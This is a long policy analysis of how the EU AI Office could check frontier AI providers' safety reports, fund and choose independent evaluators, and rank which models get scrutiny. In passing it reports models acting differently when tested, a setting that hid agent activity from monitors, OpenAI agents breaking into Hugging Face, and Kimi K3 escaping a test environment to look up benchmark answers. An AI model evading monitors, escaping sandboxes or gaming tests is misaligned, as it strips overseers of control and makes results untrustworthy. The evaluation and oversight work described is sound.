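When the Commission published the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter said in a statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. With a dozen companies, the same officials can get to know each one and notice when a report doesn't match what they heard in a meeting. Such informal checking gets harder with every new company.

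All the numbers in this rough calculation of staff time for the more formal checks are guesses. Suppose the safety unit spends half of its 4,800 casework days on Model Reports and the other half on incidents, requests and formal cases. A basic reading of a year's documents on one model takes 10 days. A thorough check, in which officials compare the report with earlier statements, read several hundred samples and question the testers, takes another 60 days.

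With the 33 models on Epoch's list, the unit could do the basic reading and a thorough check for every model. With 165 models, basic reading would take 1,650 of the 2,400 days, leaving time to check 12 models thoroughly, or about one in 14. If providers withdrew their models after two years and only 88 remained, the unit could thoroughly check 25 of them. With 306 models, it could not finish the basic reading. The share of models checked thoroughly falls much faster than the time available per model, because officials have to do the basic reading first.

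The Code's lighter duties for similar models would shorten some of these reports, but they also rely on trust. To qualify, a company compares its new model with an older one that the company considers safe. The older model can be one that was on the market before the Commission published the Code, or one whose Model Report the Office has received. The Office need not have agreed that the older model was safe, so a mistake about one model can carry over to the next.

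If the Office can't check everything, it can check a few models closely and punish the companies that misled it. Christoph puts the maximum fine for failing to supply information at 1% of turnover, but the Commission's guidelines mention only the general maximum of 3%. Article 101 refers to misleading information in the same clause as formal requests, so it is less clear whether the Office could fine a company solely for a false statement in a Model Report, which the Office never formally requested. The Office could largely avoid this problem by formally asking the company to confirm the most important statements.

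Random checks alone would be a weak deterrent. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 300 million. If the Office checks one model in 14 and has an even chance of finding a false statement, the expected fine is about 11 million euros, which the company takes in in less than ten hours. In practice the deterrent is stronger, because officials would pick suspicious cases and the scandal might cost the company more than the fine. Employees can also use the Office's whistleblower tool, which may well be the easiest way for the Office to learn about a test that a company left out of its report.

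Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Signatories must also keep detailed records on a model, including its tests and safeguards, for at least ten years after release. Officials who found a false statement in 2030 might therefore still be able to prove it and fine the company.

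Spot checks work best on factual claims. Officials can compare a reported compute figure with chip records, ask an outside evaluator how much access it had, or rerun a test to see if the score matches. In their November open letter, Pour Demain and its allies asked for this kind of checking because, according to Uuk's summary, the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations.

Honest mistakes are harder to correct this way. A company that chose the wrong tests in good faith has not misled anyone, and the Office could fine it only by showing that the company's methods fell short of the state of the art. If a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, officials who reran the same test would probably get the same result. A fine also comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

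## Independent testing by the Office, its contractors and embedded evaluators

An official at the AI Office can test a model's safeguards with an ordinary account, for example by asking how to make a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the official learns something about the safeguard but almost nothing about what the model could do without it. Companies' own testers have the same problem. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI cautiously assumed that the model could have done it and counted the refusal as a success. A company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same model, and officials reading its Model Report might not see why.

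An independent tester could settle the matter with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but only the provider can supply one.

### What a thorough test takes

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. With black-box access, the most basic kind, testers send prompts and read the answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that testers also need to examine a model's internals, because some risks don't show in its answers. The Office can legally demand this deeper access, while evaluators hired by a company have to negotiate for it.

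Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for models that the provider hosts. If testers gave an AI agent 200 tasks, ran each ten times and allowed two million tokens per attempt, they would use up to four billion tokens, which would cost €40,000 at an assumed price of €10 per million. The cost would be higher if testers retrained the model to bring out hidden abilities, or if they had to run a large open-weight model on their own chips.

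Specialists are harder to find. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks or act autonomously. A biologist has to judge whether a laboratory procedure would work, and a security expert has to judge whether an attack would succeed against a defended network. Tests for loss of control need researchers who know how models are trained. Manipulation is hard to measure without human volunteers, who have to be recruited and protected.

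The time evaluators need varies greatly. The table shows three recent assessments by METR, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception. The details come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Assessment | Staff and time | Subject |
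|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team, six days on site | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them |

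The first comes to about 15 working days and the last to about 500. Even Apollo's pilot covers only one of the four main risks, at one company.

Short assessments can still be useful. At Anthropic, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel an agent's activity, which hid it from the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems. The six days at OpenAI were less satisfactory because the investigators could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

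Testers also have to keep their work secure. A successful biology test can produce instructions too dangerous to publish, and a stolen password could give an attacker access to a model without safeguards. Charnock and Williams's team see this as a reason for testers to work in the company's offices, on its computers. They cite European Central Bank inspectors, who get a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems.

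Evaluators rarely publish prices, so any figure for the cost of a full test is a guess. If three specialists each spend 20 working days on each of the four main risks, the testing would take 240 person-days. Arranging access, security and writing up the results would add another 60. At €1,000 per person-day, staff would cost €300,000 per model. This is far more than a week of automated tests would cost, but less than Apollo is devoting to a single risk.

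### The tender for technical help

The Office's safety unit, with about 40 people, can't employ a full team for every risk. The Commission therefore set aside about €9 million from its Digital Europe Programme for outside help, with a bidding deadline of 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The contract has six lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budgets of the first four:

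- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- €2 million for cyber offence;
- €1.8 million for loss of control;
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation.

That leaves €2.28 million for the other two, which cover software for testing AI agents and risks to society, such as the erosion of democratic processes.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes the work as support for monitoring compliance, especially assessing risks at EU level. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and when the risk becomes unacceptable. They also build tests that the Commission keeps private. These tests are probably the most valuable part of the work, because a company can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

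The winner of the first lot is a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, which will develop the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio announced the award on 3 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline and six months before enforcement began. The winners of the other five lots have attracted much less publicity, so it is hard to tell how far their work has progressed.

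The tender's whole budget comes to about €275,000 for each of the 33 models on Epoch's list, or €55,000 for each of the 165 in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028. Since the budget also has to cover workshops and software, it can't fund a thorough test of every model. But a good biology test can be used on many models, and running it again costs far less than building it.

### The Scientific Panel, the Joint Research Centre and foreign institutes

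The Scientific Panel's 60 experts give the Office more specialist knowledge than it could hire, but they work for it only part-time. The panel first met in the summer of 2026. Its strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the Office should provide a secure interface for alerts and supporting evidence.

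If an alert leads to an evaluation, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint panel members to carry it out. Until then, the panel has no access of its own to a company's systems. Most alerts will probably start from published research, an incident or a reply to the Office's requests for information. The panel also supports national authorities, so the Office has to share it. If each expert gave the Office ten days a year for testing, the total would be 600 days, equal to the casework time of five people in the safety unit.

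The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published studies for the Office on topics such as safety benchmarks and compute thresholds. The Centre can help officials decide what to measure and whether a provider's method makes sense. It is less clear whether it can spare the staff to test successive frontier models.

The Office also works with other countries' AI institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to set the aims of a test and choose suitable benchmarks. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, it also covers elicitation and how to make results comparable, since two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one allows it more attempts.

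If officials trust a result from the UK institute, they don't have to repeat the test. But the institute depends on companies to grant access voluntarily, and Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Sharing results is also legally awkward, because the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, and the UK institute isn't a regulator.

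The results of a good test also go out of date. The UK AISI lists several reasons to test again after release, including new tools linked to the model and outside advances that let users get more out of it. A foreign institute's result from March may therefore be of little use in judging the version that Europeans are using in November.

### External evaluators under the Code

The Code addresses the shortage of public testers mainly by requiring signatories to find "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test each systemic-risk model, in addition to running internal tests. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets.

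There are two exceptions. The first covers models at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed. The second covers companies that searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone. These companies must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exception is unavoidable while evaluators are scarce, but it means companies can benefit from searching badly.

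Evaluators seem to be scarce. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended the Office's first workshop on testing in December 2024, but attendance is weak evidence that an organisation can evaluate models. For a July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record in AI governance. The Office selected 20 organisations, of which 19 took part. Some good evaluators may not have applied, and some of those selected may write about testing more than they do it.

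At the workshop, the Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarification, especially on how the Office would score financial and managerial independence. The Office says its views may still change.

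Public scores would make the second exception harder to abuse. If the Office had rated 15 organisations as qualified, a company that claimed it could find none would have to say which of the 15 it had approached. But strict independence rules would disqualify some of the few organisations that can do the work, so more companies could honestly use the exception. The Office will have to decide how much independence to give up in exchange for expertise, and while the field is this small, it appears that it would have to give up quite a lot.

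### Embedded evaluation

Most outside evaluators test a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside its developer long before customers see it, and the outcome depends partly on the developer's monitoring and how staff respond to a warning.

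In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. On 27 November the Office announced an online workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as an assessment in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It asks who should grade the evaluators, what access they need, how long they should stay and when a company may redact their reports. The Office will select participants based on the proposals they submit, and it cites three existing proposals as examples.

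The shortest is an open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- evaluators are independent of the company and keep editorial control;
- each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree publicly;
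- evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions;
- the company can't punish them for unwelcome conclusions, and their funding survives such conclusions;
- their access matches that of senior employees who do comparable work.

The GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues is the most detailed of the three. It focuses on companies' internal use of AI, and recommends that evaluators examine how companies monitor and restrict AI agents, as well as the alignment of the models. The paper calls for continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company that refuses a request for information should tell the evaluators why. It should name a senior employee who is accountable for its response, and serious unresolved problems should go to the board.

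The GovAI team would involve a government body only when other channels have failed, and mostly as the practice matures. This is a weakness for the Office, which could be the last to hear about a danger that evaluators had known of for months. Oddly, the Office's call doesn't list the question of when evaluators should alert a regulator, though the list is open-ended.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise the work around a company's safety claims. For example, if a company says its monitors cover every agent it runs internally, evaluators look for an agent the monitors miss, then report publicly whether the claim held up. This would suit the Office, since a Model Report already consists largely of such claims, and officials could see which ones an outsider had tried to disprove. It works less well for dangers the company never thought to make a claim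 about. The GovAI approach, which gives evaluators broad access to staff and documents, has a better chance of finding those.

Apollo's proposal addresses models that secretly work against their developers, and GovAI's addresses risks inside the company. Neither offers much on biological weapons or user manipulation, so the Office would still need conventional tests for those. The AI Evaluator Forum also says embedding should complement other oversight, not replace it.

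Martino Lena reports that Hungary has suggested the EU put its own safety teams inside frontier companies. That would remove the doubt about who the evaluators work for. But putting a team of six at each of the twelve developers on Epoch's list would require 72 people, almost twice as many as the safety unit has now.

### Independence, confidentiality and who pays

Outside testing adds little if the testers depend on the company. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this objection to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator might also soften a report in the hope that the company will invite it back.

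Tighter rules could fix much of this. US law bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at a bank they have supervised. The Office's January workshop may discuss similar cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Apollo Research already excludes staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest. The hope of future access is harder to address while the company chooses which evaluators return. If the Office made that choice, or evaluators had a right to stay for a fixed term, they would risk less by writing a critical report.

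The field is also so small that the same organisations have several roles. People from FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, all members of the consortium that tests for the Office, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Embedding could bring work to some of these organisations, so they aren't neutral about it, though they may still be right. The Office should know when an organisation that advises it on a model also works for the model's provider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

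Companies worry about their secrets, since an evaluator who sits among the staff for months will overhear things unrelated to safety and may later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can limit evaluators to certain systems, make them use company computers and check their notes before they leave. They add that a company's own employees may be free to move straight to a rival, so an evaluator bound by a cooling-off period could be the smaller risk.

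The legal worry is more convincing. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an embedded evaluator's records could end up in court the same way. As long as embedding is voluntary, a company that accepts evaluators takes on a risk that its less careful competitors avoid. In Europe, the Office could presumably request the evaluators' reports from the company, which would help officials but might make the company more guarded. Requiring all frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators would remove the disadvantage of going first, but not the temptation to keep awkward things out of writing.

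At the €300,000 guessed above, a full test would cost about 1% as much as a €30 million training run, so a company that can afford to train a model above 10^25 FLOP can afford the test. But an evaluator paid by the company wants to keep its customer. The Forum's letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings, yet an evaluator could still lose next year's contract because of them. Public money would avoid this problem but is scarce, and philanthropic money raises Bak-Coleman's question about the donors' investments. The cleanest arrangement is probably for companies to pay and for someone else to choose the evaluator.

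### How many models the Office could test in depth

The Office hasn't said how many models it expects to test. The table gives a rough estimate, assuming that each model takes 300 working days to test. It also assumes that the safety unit spends a quarter of its 4,800 casework days on testing, and that a third of the tender money pays for model testing over three years, at €1,000 a day.

| Source of testers | Days a year | Models a year |
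|---|---|---|
| Safety unit | 1,200 | 4 |
| Contractors | About 1,000 | 3 |
| Scientific Panel, at ten days per expert | 600 | 2 |
| Total | About 2,800 | 9 |

Nine models would be between a fifth and a half of the 20 to 40 that probably have to comply in full today, and about one in 18 of the 165 that may exist worldwide at the end of 2028. If half of the 40 new posts planned for 2027 went to the safety unit, the number would rise from nine to about 11.

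The number of models the Office could test each year depends heavily on what counts as a thorough test. At 150 days per model, it could test about 19, and at 600 days, fewer than five. To match Apollo's pilot, it would need all 2,800 days to cover five or six companies for a single risk.

The UK institute's record suggests that even nine may be too high an estimate. The institute reported at the end of 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, with a technical staff that had grown to about 90. At the same rate per person, 40 people would test about seven a year if they did not also have to read Model Reports and prepare legal cases.

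Evaluators hired by companies could raise the total considerably. Testing 40 models in a year would take 12,000 working days, or about 60 specialists working 200 days each. Testing 165 models would take almost 250 specialists. The Code's exception for similarly safe models would reduce both numbers, and evaluators could reuse many of their tests. But the Office and every company that trains models above 10^25 FLOP would be competing for the same biologists and security experts.

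## Choosing between frontier and trailing models

If the AI Office can test about nine models a year in depth, officials have to choose which ones. They also have to choose which Model Reports to read closely and which companies to question. The Act leaves nearly all these choices to them.

### How much freedom the Office has

Under the Act's enforcement articles, which mostly use the word "may", the Commission can request information, evaluate a model or impose a fine, but it doesn't have to open a case just because a model is above the 10^25 FLOP line. Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for documents, so officials can begin with little work and stop early. They are already selective. In August 2026, they sent questions about systemic risk to only some developers of the most advanced models.

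EU judges have accepted this kind of selection in competition law. In the Automec judgment of 1992, the Court of First Instance held that the Commission may set priorities and need not investigate every complaint, although it must examine each one carefully and give reasons for rejecting it. The same reasoning would probably protect the Office if someone complained that it had ignored a particular model.

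The Office has less freedom in what it can demand. Under the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, a decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means and a time limit, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Officials therefore couldn't ask every provider for its weights as a precaution. EU law also requires them to treat similar cases alike, so they should record why they prioritised one model over another in case a company's lawyers ask.

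The Office cannot waive the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which bind the provider of every systemic-risk model, however little attention the model gets. For every model, the Office must also register each notification, answer each rebuttal and read the first report of each serious incident. If the Office does not supervise a model, no national authority can do so instead.

Triage works best if providers don't know what priority their models have, because a provider that knew officials would only skim its Model Report would have less reason to test the model properly.

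### The tiers already in the Code

The European Commission says on its web page for the Code of Practice that the safety chapter is relevant only to a "small number of providers". The chapter still allows signatories to do less for models that pose less risk. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a principle of proportionality, under which the level of detail in a company's documents should match the risk, and adds several specific exemptions.

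The main ones are for a "similarly safe or safer model". To use them, a company picks a "safe reference model", usually an older one, and compares the new model with it. The company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model qualifies if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
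- nothing else the company knows about it, such as its architecture, tools or safeguards, makes it materially riskier.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for the biological weapons risk but not for the cyberattack risk. The table shows the effects of this status and of the Code's other tiers.

| What the company can skip or shorten | For which models | What it must still do |
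|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Similarly safe or safer models | Run its own state-of-the-art tests |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Similarly safe or safer models | Monitor the model in other ways |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Similarly safe or safer models | Send the full report to the Office |
| Six-monthly updates | Models the company has surpassed, and those that are similarly safe or safer for every risk | Update the report after material changes |
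| The Code's security measures | Models less capable than at least one open-weight model | Meet Article 55's general duty on cybersecurity |
| Some detail in the Model Report | Models from small and mid-sized firms | Cover every topic |

These exemptions save companies more work than they save the Office. Officials still receive a Model Report for every model, and they have an extra argument to check when a company claims that its model is similarly safe to a reference model. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or complete all the work it skipped.

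New companies can rarely use the main exemption. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well enough to compare a new model with them, but to use another company's model for the comparison, it needs all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Downloading an open-weight model would probably not be enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. OpenAI and Google can compare a new model with several of their own, while a company whose first model is two years behind the frontier has to do the full assessment.

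The security exemption could cover far more models. It exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a better one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No proprietary model available to the public before September 2026 had reached 337. By this measure, the providers of almost all older models could claim the exemption.

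Officials should be wary of claims based on one general score. A model can be weaker overall and still answer questions about viruses more accurately, and the Code doesn't explain how to weigh one capability against another.

The terms for small firms depend on a company's size, not on the danger of its model. The EU counts companies with fewer than 250 employees as small or medium-sized, and those with fewer than 750 as small mid-caps, subject to financial limits. Few of them can pay for a training run above 10^25 FLOP, but a well-funded AI laboratory can stay under 750 employees. Such a company could release a model near the frontier with a less detailed report than Google's. It may also ask the Office for help with outside evaluation, which adds to the Office's work.

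### How to rank the models

The Code's exemptions don't establish which of two models officials should examine first. An appendix lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, from offensive cyber skills to the number of users, but doesn't weight them. Most practical rankings would start with one of six criteria.

**Training compute** is the easiest measure to use, because the Office has a figure for every model whose provider has notified it, often months before release. But developers can greatly improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after pre-training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Officials who ranked models by pre-training compute would have ranked the two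 equally. Epoch AI warns that some post-trained variants could be significant in their own right.

**Benchmarks** often don't measure the abilities that make a model dangerous. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, it scored close to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, a British government test then found that K3's cyber skills were far behind those of frontier models. Officials who relied on the popular benchmarks in July would have overestimated K3's danger. In October, they would have underestimated the danger of K3.1 Pro if they had relied on the British test of K3 without repeating it on the newer model.

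**The number of users** is a good guide to the risk of harmful manipulation, because the harm grows with the audience. The Act's annex on designation presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a single user may be enough to cause harm with biological weapons, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing had no customers. The count can also leave out people who run downloaded models, because they don't have to register.

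**Open weights** matter because the provider cannot undo their release. In deciding which open-weight models to prioritise, it would make sense for officials to ask whether a model is better than anything people can already download. If they gave every open-weight model high priority, they would spend as much time on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, as on K3.1 Pro.

**Autonomy and access to tools** make a model more dangerous because it can act on its mistakes as well as describe them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. But much of a model's autonomy comes from the software around it, which the provider or a customer can change at any time. Officials would have to revise a ranking based on these traits constantly, and for open-weight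 models they would rarely hear about the changes.

**The provider's record** is a useful guide if it covers late reports and misleading answers to the Office, but a poor one if it consists mainly of incidents that companies have disclosed. In that case, OpenAI and Anthropic would look worse because they disclosed what their models did in the summer, while a company that rarely looks for problems would have a clean record. The Office also can't use this criterion for new companies, which have no record.

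Ranking models separately for each of the Code's four main risks would be better than combining the six criteria into one score, which would hide the differences between risks. A model's worst result should then determine how much attention it gets. Before release, officials may know little besides the model's training compute and the provider's record. After release, tests for dangerous capabilities should count most, though the number of users is important for the risk of manipulation. Officials would have to review a model's ranking after major post-training, a serious incident or the release of its weights.

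### Two hundred days for some, twelve for the rest

The earlier calculation gave the safety unit 4,800 casework days a year. If officials divided them equally among the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, each model would get 29 days. They could instead give 200 days to each of 15 frontier models, roughly the number that the forecast expects to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run each year:

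15 × 200 = 3,000 days

(4,800 − 3,000) ÷ 150 = 12 days for each trailing model

The frontier models get almost seven times as much attention as they would under an equal split. Each trailing model loses 17 days, more than half of its equal share. Some of these 150 trailing models would be only a year or two old, and a few would have been the most capable models when they came out.

Twelve days per trailing model is enough for the basic reading of a year's documents, which an earlier example put at ten days. The two days left over for each of the 150 models add up to 300. If a thorough check takes 60 days, officials could examine five models closely, or one in 30. They could choose all five on suspicion, but if they picked one or two at random, other companies couldn't be sure of avoiding a check.

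The result depends mostly on the number of frontier models and on how long the older ones stay on the market.

| Frontier models | Days for each | Trailing models | Days for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | 150 | 12 |
| 15 | 150 | 150 | 17 |
| 15 | 220 | 150 | 10 |
| 15 | 200 | 73, if models leave after two years | 25 |
| 7 | 200 | 158 | 22 |
| 24 | 200 | 141 | 0 |

The example assumes seven new frontier models in 2028, the bottom of the forecast's range. The top is 35, but at 200 days each, the unit would run out of time with 24. The example also leaves no time in reserve. If a case took 750 days, as in the earlier illustration of the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries, and officials took all of that time from the trailing models, each trailing model would be left with seven days, which is too few to finish even the basic reading.

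Taking the time from the frontier models would cut each one's total by 50 days, or a quarter. Officials might prefer this if they have learned a lot about those models from the case. The example assumes that the unit does not get faster with practice. That is probably too pessimistic, since a specialist who has read fifty Model Reports should need less than ten days for the next one.

### What twelve days could miss

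Twelve days may be plenty for a model that is two years old and runs only on its provider's servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what can go wrong with a model that is only a few months behind. It is unclear whether it is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters but seems to use only some of them on each token. If it uses 60 billion per token, pre-training would cross the threshold at about 28 trillion tokens. Post-training counts too, so K3.1 Pro could be above the threshold even if K3 was below it.

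Suppose that the Office did supervise K3 and, after the British test in the summer, put it among the trailing models for cyberattacks. Under the Commission's guidelines, K3.1 Pro is still the same model, because Moonshot developed it from the same pre-training run, so officials would not receive a new notification. A signatory would have to update its Model Report, but officials would already have decided to read that company's reports quickly.

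Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on Friday, 23 October 2026, and published the weights on 4 November, which left only seven full working days to reconsider. With the Code's extension of 15 business days, a signatory's full Model Report would have been due on 13 November. The interim report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable but doesn't have to include the test results. The Office might therefore have received those results nine days after anyone could download the model.

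Before the open release, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data as a precaution. According to Constantin, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the software-flaw test, compared with 81% for the released version. The additional training had raised the score by 57 percentage points over K3's, and removing the material lowered it by less than ten. The released model was therefore safer than it might have been, but much better at hacking than the one officials would have assessed in the summer.

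Removing the data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, or run it without the provider's filters. To give it knowledge it never acquired, they would have to teach it the missing material, which takes more data and skill than removing refusals. If this turns out to be easier than Moonshot expected, nobody can recall the copies.

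The open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than K3.1 Pro. "Flash" usually means a smaller, faster model, so this one might well rank near the bottom by training compute.

### How long a trailing model stays behind

Raschka measured the lag between open and proprietary models as the time between the release of an open model's weights and the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score. K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days was not unusually short. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks a model can complete, and put the lag at about 4.4 months.

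These figures probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Companies may have had equally capable models in private for some time before releasing one, and the British test of K3 suggests that the gap in cyber skills can be wider than the gap in general ability. The lag also grows between releases. K3.1 Pro, still the leading open model, was 93 days behind by early December.

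Even so, a lag of two to six months is short compared with the time the Office's procedures take. In the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries, the Office had not opened a formal investigation by early December, about 15 weeks after the first formal requests. If officials had begun a similar inquiry on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, people could have downloaded a model with the same general score before two-thirds of that time had passed.

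This does give officials some warning. If a frontier model proves dangerous in one area, they can expect an open-weight model with similar abilities within months and have tests ready for it. Much of their work on the frontier model would then help with trailing models, so they could do more in the 12 days.

Lower prices also make these capabilities available to more people. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored only three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

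Suppose, for example, that the cost of a given level of capability fell tenfold a year. A hacking campaign that needs €10,000 of model use today would need €1,000 in a year and €100 in two. Even if the model were no more capable, a criminal could run many more attempts, and far more criminals could afford to start. Defenders would also benefit from the lower prices.

### When an older model adds little risk

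The best argument for spending little time on trailing models is that an attacker who can use a better model doesn't need a worse one. If OpenAI keeps an old model on its servers alongside a more capable one, and protects both equally well, the old model adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do. By the time a model is trailing, software companies will also have had months to fix the flaws it can find. The Code's exemptions for similarly safe models and for security rest on much the same reasoning.

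The argument also applies to some open-weight models. If V4.1-Flash was already available and better at exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro may not have added much to the risk of that kind of attack, despite its sharp improvement over K3.

But attackers need a model that will carry out their requests, and the most capable models often refuse. Providers of closed models can train them to refuse, and can also monitor accounts and block customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. An open-weight model with the same abilities would be more dangerous, even if it came out a year later, because users could remove its safeguards. Constantin notes safety researchers' warnings that open models' safeguards lag behind those of closed models even before users tamper with them.

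The Office should therefore compare each model with the best one that attackers can already use without effective safeguards, usually an open-weight one. If a hosted model is weaker than that in every dangerous area, it deserves little of the Office's time, unless it has so many users that manipulation is a concern. The Office should give much more time to an open-weight model that is better than every earlier one in any of those areas, even if it is six months behind the frontier.

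Old models can also become more dangerous without any change to their weights, because people find better ways to use them or connect them to new tools. And the argument depends on someone having established what the trailing model can do. Many of these models will come from companies that test little, so officials may know that a model is behind on general benchmarks but not whether it is behind in biology.

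Treating the leading open-weight models as a separate group would take few extra days. Suppose five of the 150 trailing models set a new record among downloadable models in a dangerous area each year, and the Office gives each of those five 100 days. If the other 145 keep their 12 days, the 15 frontier models would still get about 170 days each instead of 200. That seems a good trade, because the frontier companies can change or withdraw a hosted model after officials find a problem, but Moonshot can't withdraw K3.1 Pro.

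Those 100 days would be most useful before the weights are released. The Code lists delaying the release of a model's parameters as an example of a safety measure, and Moonshot's 12-day gap was a short delay of this kind. In a compliance dialogue, the Office could ask the developer of a record-setting model to offer it only through an API for two or three months before releasing the weights. If the developer refused, the Office would need evidence of a serious risk to delay the release.

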